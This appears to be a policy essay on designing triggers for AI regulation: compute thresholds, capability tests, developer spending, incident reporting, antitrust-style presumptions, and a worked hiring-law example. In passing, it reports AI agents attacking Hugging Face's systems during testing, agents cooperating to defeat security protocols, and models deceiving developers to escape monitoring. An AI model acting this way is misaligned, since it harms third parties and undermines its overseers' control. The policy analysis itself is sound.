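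The later rows probably overstate how efficient training will become. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes a training run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. Many real improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, so a rate estimated at the frontier may not hold for much smaller models.

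How much the missed models matter depends on the harm. If the worry is that the newest models will behave in ways nobody has seen before, models that are only as capable as the best ones from three years earlier are probably safe to ignore, because many people will have used and studied similar models. But if a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, that capability is just as dangerous three years after it first appears, and many more people can afford it by then.

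Lowering the compute threshold sixfold every year would keep the same capabilities covered, but it would also bring in many more developers. Even a fixed threshold tends to cover more developers over time, because chips get cheaper and companies spend more on them. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that more developers may cross the threshold for this reason. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a growing number of harmful models while covering a growing number of harmless ones.

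Distillation makes a compute threshold even less reliable. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and give it many of the same skills. Counting the compute used to produce those answers, as the EU does for synthetic data, only partly solves this. Producing a trillion tokens with the 200-billion-parameter model described earlier would take about 4 × 10^23 operations, a thirtieth of the compute used to train that model.

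Training compute also doesn't measure how people use a model after training. Many models solve harder problems when they spend longer reasoning, and a company can run one copy or thousands. The model behind the Hugging Face attack would have had the same training compute even if OpenAI had run a single agent.

### Testing what a model can do

Legislators could instead rely on a model's tested capabilities, the developer's size or spending, or reports of incidents. These triggers detect different things, and some do so much later than others.

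| Trigger | What it detects | Earliest it can apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | A large training run | Before training |
| Tested capability | A dangerous skill that testers manage to bring out | Partway through training |
| Developer's spending | A company with the means to build advanced models | Before the company designs the model |
| Incident report | Harm, or a near miss if the definition includes one | After the event |

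Capability tests measure something much closer to the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Some developers already specify in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards, and a legislature could do the same.

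Such a trigger would be only as reliable as its tests. In a 2025 call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, judged that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected of them. A test can show that a model has a dangerous skill, but a low score may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to prompt the model. If a high score brings burdensome duties, the developer has little reason to keep looking for a way to get one.

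A trigger set at a fixed test score also goes out of date. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A trigger set at 85% in early 2023 would have picked out the most capable model, but two years later it would have covered many ordinary ones.

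Pretraining loss would give an earlier reading of capability. It measures how badly a model predicts text during the first and usually longest stage of training, so a lower loss generally means a more capable model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and commit not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

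Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a regulatory threshold. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ a great deal in what they can do. Regulators would also have to make every company measure loss on the same text, since some text is much easier to predict than other text.

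Even a perfect capability test would come too late to trigger some precautions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a duty to isolate agents securely has to apply before anyone knows the test results.

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the trigger should be based on the company instead of the model. A law could cover any developer whose yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds some large sum. Many of the relevant risks depend on how a company operates, including what it lets its models do internally and how well it protects them from theft, whether or not their training used more than 10^26 operations.

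Kaplan's account of compute offers the strongest support for this approach. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company that finds more efficient methods may train its best model cheaply, but only after paying for many experiments. Its total spending would include those experiments even if the cost of its final training run did not.

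A duty on the company could also produce information that isn't in any model's training record. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute. Reports on oversight might have exposed OpenAI's failure to keep its agents isolated from one another.

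Michigan's House Bill 4668 would use a trigger of this kind. The Reason Foundation reports that the bill has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100m in the past year and $5m on any one model. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed voter initiative, lists valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue, compute and number of staff. It also adds a capability requirement, as does a similar proposal that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described in January.

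Spending is a better measure than revenue, the measure California and New York use. A start-up with $5bn from investors and no product has no revenue, but it may be able to train a model as dangerous as any other company's. California's SB 53 also uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company could release several models before it counts as large.

Size triggers exclude small developers by design. In findings reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation. Distillation makes that more likely, because it lets a small company acquire capabilities that a large one paid to develop. For the next few years, though, the newest capabilities will probably appear first at companies that spend billions,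 and a spending test would identify those companies more reliably than a fixed compute threshold.

### Waiting for an incident report

An incident report doesn't require predicting which model or company will be dangerous, but it comes after something has gone wrong. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours.

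These deadlines are useful only if the definition of a reportable incident covers the right events. California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The definition probably explains why. It covers a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

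So even this effects-based trigger did not cover the kind of event that most worried its supporters. A legislature could correct that by requiring a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to somebody else's computers, whether or not anyone is hurt. The duty should apply regardless of the developer's size or the amount of compute used to train the model. Covering a developer unnecessarily would impose little burden, since a developer with no incidents would have nothing to report.

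California may move in this direction. In September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) called for stronger rules, citing agents working together to defeat security protocols. In November, the Governor published recommendations for wider incident reporting, baseline standards that all AI companies must meet, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. These were still recommendations four months after the attack.

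*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Incident reports ease this dilemma when early incidents are small and resemble the later, larger ones. The Hugging Face attack provided a lesson of this kind with fairly little harm. With an engineered pathogen, there may be no small incident first, and a report filed within 24 hours would come too late for the people killed by the first release.

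## Combining a simple screen with an effects test

Legislators can combine a simple test that they can apply early with an accurate one that needs evidence they don't yet have. In this two-stage trigger, they use the simple test to decide which firms must produce evidence, then use the evidence to decide which of those firms owe expensive duties. Three antitrust tools besides quick look work in much this way, and each has a close match in AI law.

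### Presuming harm from market shares

American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, so a court has to forecast a merger's effects. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court made this easier by holding that a merger is illegal if it creates a firm with a large market share and makes the market much more concentrated, unless the firms clearly show that it is unlikely to harm competition. The case involved the second and third largest of 42 banks in the Philadelphia area. Their merger would have given them at least 30% of the area's commercial banking, and they failed to show that it was unlikely to harm competition.

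American authorities now measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. Suppose five firms have shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100, or 2,250. If the firms with 20% and 10% merge, it rises by 400 to 2,650. Under federal guidelines from 2023, the authorities presume harm if a merger raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market.

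The government has to define the market and prove the shares. The firms can then produce evidence that the shares are misleading. In *General Dynamics* (1974), coal companies did this by showing that one of them had already promised most of its reserves to customers, so its past sales exaggerated its ability to compete. Under an influential 1990 appeals court ruling, the government must still persuade the court after the firms produce such evidence. A presumption can shift only the job of producing evidence, as it does here, or it can also decide who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, so a drafter should specify which.

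Economists can test a numerical screen like this one. Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston argued in 2022, using theory and market data, that the change in the index is a better guide to harm than its level. They also argued that the thresholds then in force probably let many harmful mergers through. Other economists have compared prices before and after mergers, but they can't do this for mergers that authorities blocked.

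Colorado has proposed a similar presumption for its law on automated decisions. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) would presume that software materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker saw the output before deciding (or it filtered what they saw), and the decision was consistent with the output. In the hiring example, this would cover every rejection that the recruiter confirmed after seeing the score. It would be up to the employer to rebut the presumption, which is reasonable because the employer holds the recruiter's records.

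The department asked for comments on two versions of the rebuttal. Under the stricter version, the employer might show that the recruiter recorded an independent judgement before seeing the score. Under the looser one, the employer could show that a recruiter with enough authority and understanding reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the decision.

Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce writes in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that the department's October draft adopted the looser version. Crenshaw welcomed that choice but objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it covers a recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. That is a fair description of the presumption, but correlation can be a good enough reason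 to ask for evidence, just as market shares can be in a merger case even though they don't prove that the merger will be harmful.

The looser rebuttal is a more serious problem because it would let an employer with a careful recruiter escape the law, much as California's rules do. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) calls evidence of procedure, such as a reviewer's training, a poor proxy for the ability to override a system. A judgement the recruiter recorded before seeing the score is better evidence of how much the score mattered.

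Both sides wanted further changes. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) asked for a presumption that general-purpose tools fall outside the law whenever a person keeps full authority to decide. The state would then have to prove otherwise, and it doesn't have the records. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations complained that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility".

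### A safe harbour with limits

The EU generally presumes that a vertical agreement, meaning one between a supplier and a buyer, is harmless if neither firm has more than 30% of its market. This safe harbour, in a regulation that the Commission renewed in 2022, exempts such agreements from the ban on restrictive agreements. The theory is that a manufacturer with a small share can't do much harm by restricting the shops that sell its products, because customers can buy another brand. Certain terms, such as minimum resale prices, remove the exemption however small the firms are.

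A firm that relies on the safe harbour has to show that it qualifies. An authority can withdraw the exemption from a particular agreement if it proves that the agreement does more harm than good. Above the 30% threshold, an agreement is presumed neither lawful nor unlawful, and the authority has to examine its effects.

The Commission has very rarely withdrawn the exemption. One example is its 1992 decision against the German ice cream maker Langnese-Iglo, which had required shops to sell only its products. Firms don't have to report exempt agreements, so authorities have little chance to discover the harmful ones. The rarity of withdrawals therefore may not mean that exempt agreements are nearly always harmless.

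The EU AI Act's Article 6(3) exemptions for minor tasks work similarly. A system that profiles people loses the exemption, much as setting minimum prices removes an exemption in antitrust. The European Commission tells vendors to record which condition they rely on and why the system does not profile anyone, which gives authorities some reasoning to check.

### Thresholds with rebuttal

The Digital Markets Act starts with the size of a platform. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has annual EU revenue of at least €7.5bn or a market value of at least €75bn, and one of its services has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. A company that meets these thresholds must notify the Commission, but it can submit evidence that the service is not an important gateway between businesses and their customers.

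Deutscher contrasts this with Germany's rules on powerful platforms, which have no numerical thresholds. The German authority must investigate each company before designating it. The EU's approach leaves companies to find most of the evidence, including evidence against designation.

Apple used the rebuttal in November 2025, when its advertising and maps services reached the thresholds. In February 2026, the Commission decided not to designate either service, citing their limited reach and influence in the EU, as PYMNTS's *European Commission Says Apple Maps and Ads Fall Outside EU Gatekeeper Rules* (2026) reports. In the first round of decisions in 2023 and 2024, the Commission designated 22 services, while seven others, including Gmail, Bing and Apple's iMessage, avoided designation through rebuttals. If those decisions were correct, about a quarter of the services that met the thresholds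 were false positives.

The Commission can also correct false negatives by designating services that fall below the thresholds. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be gatekeepers, as the two largest in the EU, although they did not meet the numerical criteria (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft decision was ready by October.

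The EU AI Act's compute threshold for general-purpose models works in almost the same way. Providers must notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold, they can rebut the presumption that follows, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The main difference is that a platform's number of users is directly related to how many businesses depend on it and, unlike training compute, remains a meaningful measure as technology improves.

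### The cost of two stages

The earlier illustration had 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 were harmful, and a duty that cost $0.1m for each harmless system it covered. *B* was the avoidable loss, in millions of dollars, from each harmful system that the trigger missed. The same figures can show whether two stages would be worthwhile.

Suppose a broad purpose screen costs $2,000 per system, or $2m in all, and flags 90 of the harmful systems and 450 of the harmless ones. An effects test on these 540 systems, at $40,000 each, costs $21.6m. As before, it identifies 80% of the harmful systems tested and wrongly keeps 10% of the harmless ones, so the duty covers 72 harmful systems and 45 harmless ones. Needless compliance costs $4.5m, and the trigger misses 28 harmful systems. The total cost, in millions of dollars, is 28*B* + 28.1.

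| Choice | Total cost ($m) | Cost when *B* = 1 ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form-based trigger, no evasion | 40*B* + 20 | 60 |
| Form-based trigger, half of covered firms escape | 70*B* + 11 | 81 |
| Effects-based trigger | 20*B* + 49 | 69 |
| Purpose screen, then effects test | 28*B* + 28.1 | 56.1 |
| Purpose screen alone | 10*B* + 47 | 57 |
| Cover every system | 90 | 90 |

If the purpose screen alone is ruled out, the form-based trigger without evasion is still cheapest when *B* is between about 0.33 and 0.68. The two-stage trigger is cheapest between about 0.68 and 2.2, and above that, covering every system is cheaper. Applying the effects test to all 1,000 systems is never cheapest, because $18.4m goes to testing systems that the screen would have removed.

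These results assume that the effects test is as accurate on the flagged systems as on all 1,000. It may be less accurate, because the screen removes spell-checkers and other easy cases and leaves the harder ones. When *B* is 1, the test must identify at least about 76% of the flagged harmful systems for the two-stage trigger to keep its advantage over the form-based one. If half of the covered firms would evade the form-based trigger, the test only has to identify about 52%.

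Firms could also evade the effects test by reporting flattering statistics. If a quarter of the 72 harmful systems escaped this way, the two-stage trigger would cost $74.1m when *B* is 1. That is still less than the cost of the half-evaded form-based trigger, and less than the $89m cost of an effects-based trigger that misses a quarter of the harmful systems it would otherwise have caught.

The purpose screen alone is a stronger alternative. It costs only $0.9m more than the two-stage trigger when *B* is 1, and it is the cheapest choice when *B* is between 1.05 and 4.3. The effects test saves $40.5m in needless compliance, but it costs $21.6m and releases 18 harmful systems.

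The value of the second stage therefore depends largely on how much the duty costs. If the duty costs $10,000 for each harmless system instead of $100,000, the purpose screen alone is always cheaper than two stages. If it costs $300,000, the two-stage trigger is the cheapest choice when *B* is between about 0.5 and 3.7. A law that requires both cheap notices and expensive audits should use the purpose screen alone for the notices and add the effects test for the audits.

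### Drafting a trigger for hiring

The drafter can define the activity precisely and the technology broadly: "This Act applies to an employer that uses a computer program to help decide whom to interview, hire or promote." The employer in the hiring example would know before buying the model that this wording covered them. The wording leaves out targeted job advertisements, because an employer can't give notice to people who never see the advertisement. Discrimination law can still apply to such advertisements.

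The word "help" needs a definition, or employers will argue that their recruiters make every decision themselves. The drafter could add that a program helps to decide "if anyone taking part in the decision sees its output about an applicant beforehand, or if the output determines which applications they see." This covers scores, AI-written summaries and filters that hide weak applications. Unlike Colorado's draft presumption, it doesn't require the decision to match the output, because an employer has to give notice before anyone knows whether the two will match.

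Exemptions should cover named tasks, such as scheduling interviews, deleting exact duplicates and translating whole documents. Human review should not be grounds for an exemption, because experiments don't show that it reliably makes a model harmless.

The drafter also has to decide whether to exempt small employers. California's rules cover only businesses that have more than about $28m in annual revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that Colorado's law applies regardless of size and includes nonprofits. Colorado's approach is better for notices and records, because they cost little and an applicant wrongly rejected by a small firm loses as much as one wrongly rejected by a large firm. Size matters more for the effects test, since a firm with 200 applicants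 a year can't produce reliable statistics.

An employer that claims an exemption should have to prove that it qualifies. If it claims that its model's scores made no difference, it should have to show this with records made at the time, such as the judgements recruiters made on a random sample of applications before seeing the scores.

To justify an audit, the regulator should have to point to a specific reason, such as a large gap between men and women. It shouldn't have to prove discrimination, because the audit is meant to find out whether there is any. California already exempts some employers from a duty based on their software's effects. Zweifel-Keegan explains that businesses must generally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human. An employer is exempt if it uses the software only to assess ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't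 unlawfully discriminate.

The duties could then increase as follows:

| Who owes the duty | What they must do |
| --- | --- |
| Every employer that the Act covers | Notify applicants, enter the program in a public register, and keep its outputs with the final decisions |
| An employer that rejects someone | Explain the program's part in the decision |
| An employer that rejects someone without a person judging the application | Have a person reconsider the decision on request |
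| An employer with at least 3,000 applicants a year, or the vendor on behalf of smaller customers | Compare selection rates every year, using the regulator's method |
| An employer or vendor that finds a ratio below 0.8 that is unlikely to be chance, or that fails to make the comparison | Pay for an independent audit, including a test of recruiters with planted errors |

The threshold of 3,000 applicants is roughly the number needed to detect a difference between selection rates of 20% and 16% if half the applicants are women.

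The drafter could base the explanation on the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft of the state's rules. In one of its examples, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated score counted as much as the interviewers' scores. If a score was a principal reason for the rejection, the employer would also have to disclose the score and identify the personal data behind it. In the Chamber's comments on a related rule about access requests, Crenshaw warns that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. That is a valid concern for fraud detection, but a single hiring score reveals very little about a model.

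Under this trigger, the employer with 10,000 applicants would have to give notice and keep records from the first day, whether or not its recruiter was careful. Its model advances 20% of men and 14% of women, so the yearly comparison would also lead to an audit. If retraining closed the gap, the audit duty would end, but the employer would still have to give notice and keep records. If it switched the model from hiring to handling customer complaints, it would have no duties under the Act.

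A firm with 200 applicants would give notice, keep records and explain its rejections, while its vendor made the comparison. The firm could not avoid an audit by paying someone to click "confirm", because human review would not affect whether it owed one. It might still do so to avoid reconsidering rejections, so the regulator should not count a reviewer who adds nothing.

### Checking the trigger after adoption

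Regulators need to check for harmful systems among those that don't require an audit, because nobody else is likely to. In the illustration, the effects test clears 423 of the systems that the purpose screen flagged, and 18 of these are harmful. A random sample of 100 would contain about four harmful systems. One year's sample would give only a rough estimate, since finding four would be consistent with about five to 42 harmful systems among the 423. Regulators should also sample the 460 systems that the screen never flagged, of which 10 are harmful.

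Inspectors should use a different test from the one that cleared these systems, since repeating that one would probably produce many of the same errors. They could arrange interviews for a random group of rejected applicants, or submit test applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The employers should not know about inspections in advance.

These checks cost money that legislators don't always provide. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the new law's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional employee. At $40,000 per assessment, that would pay for one inspection.

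From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must also report each year on how many enforcement actions the office has brought and how often it has given firms time to correct a violation. These figures will show how active the office is, but a low number could mean either that firms are complying or that nobody is looking for violations. It would be more useful to collect every confirmed case of harm, whether from a court, a complaint or a journalist, and record whether the rules had required an audit of the system. If most of the harm came from systems that were exempt from audits, the effects test would be failing. Complaints are an incomplete guide, but they become more useful when every applicant receives notice that an employer uses software.

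Changes in staffing can reveal evasion. If many employers hired reviewers just before the law took effect, and those reviewers almost never disagreed with the software, the employers were probably trying to avoid the duty to reconsider rejections. A regulator can find this pattern by comparing payroll data with the records employers must already keep.

Avoidance of a numerical threshold shows up in data in a similar way. French firms take on several extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and economists have found unusually many firms with 49. Suppose that before the law, about 50 employers reported between 2,900 and 3,000 applicants a year and another 50 reported between 3,000 and 3,100. If those numbers became 80 and 20 afterwards, about 30 employers had probably found a way to stay below the threshold, perhaps by closing vacancies early or recruiting through a subsidiary.

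The law should also set a date for reviewing the trigger. The European Commission must review the Digital Markets Act every three years, according to its *DMA Review*. In its first review, published in April 2026, the Commission found the Act "fit for purpose", but AEI's *The EU's Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting* criticises it for assessing its own law. An agency that enforces a law has an interest in finding that it works, so a legislature would do better to give the data to an outside body and let that body publish its own conclusions.

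A review is easier to ignore if the law continues unchanged afterwards. The EU's safe harbour for vertical agreements expires in 2034, so the Commission will have to justify renewing it. The hiring trigger's exemptions and 3,000-applicant threshold could similarly expire after five years, while the basic duties remained. If legislators did nothing, the duties would then cover more employers, which gives businesses a reason to cooperate with the review.

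Researchers will soon be able to compare two triggers in practice. From 1 January 2027, California's rules will exempt hiring software when a person is properly involved in the decision, while Colorado's initial test is whether the software influenced the decision. Many large employers recruit in both states with the same software. If they add reviewers only in California and the gap in selection rates between men and women stays the same, that would be good evidence that California's exemption changes staffing without helping applicants. The comparison will be less clear if Colorado keeps the looser rebuttal in its October draft, because employers could then use reviewers to avoid the law there too.
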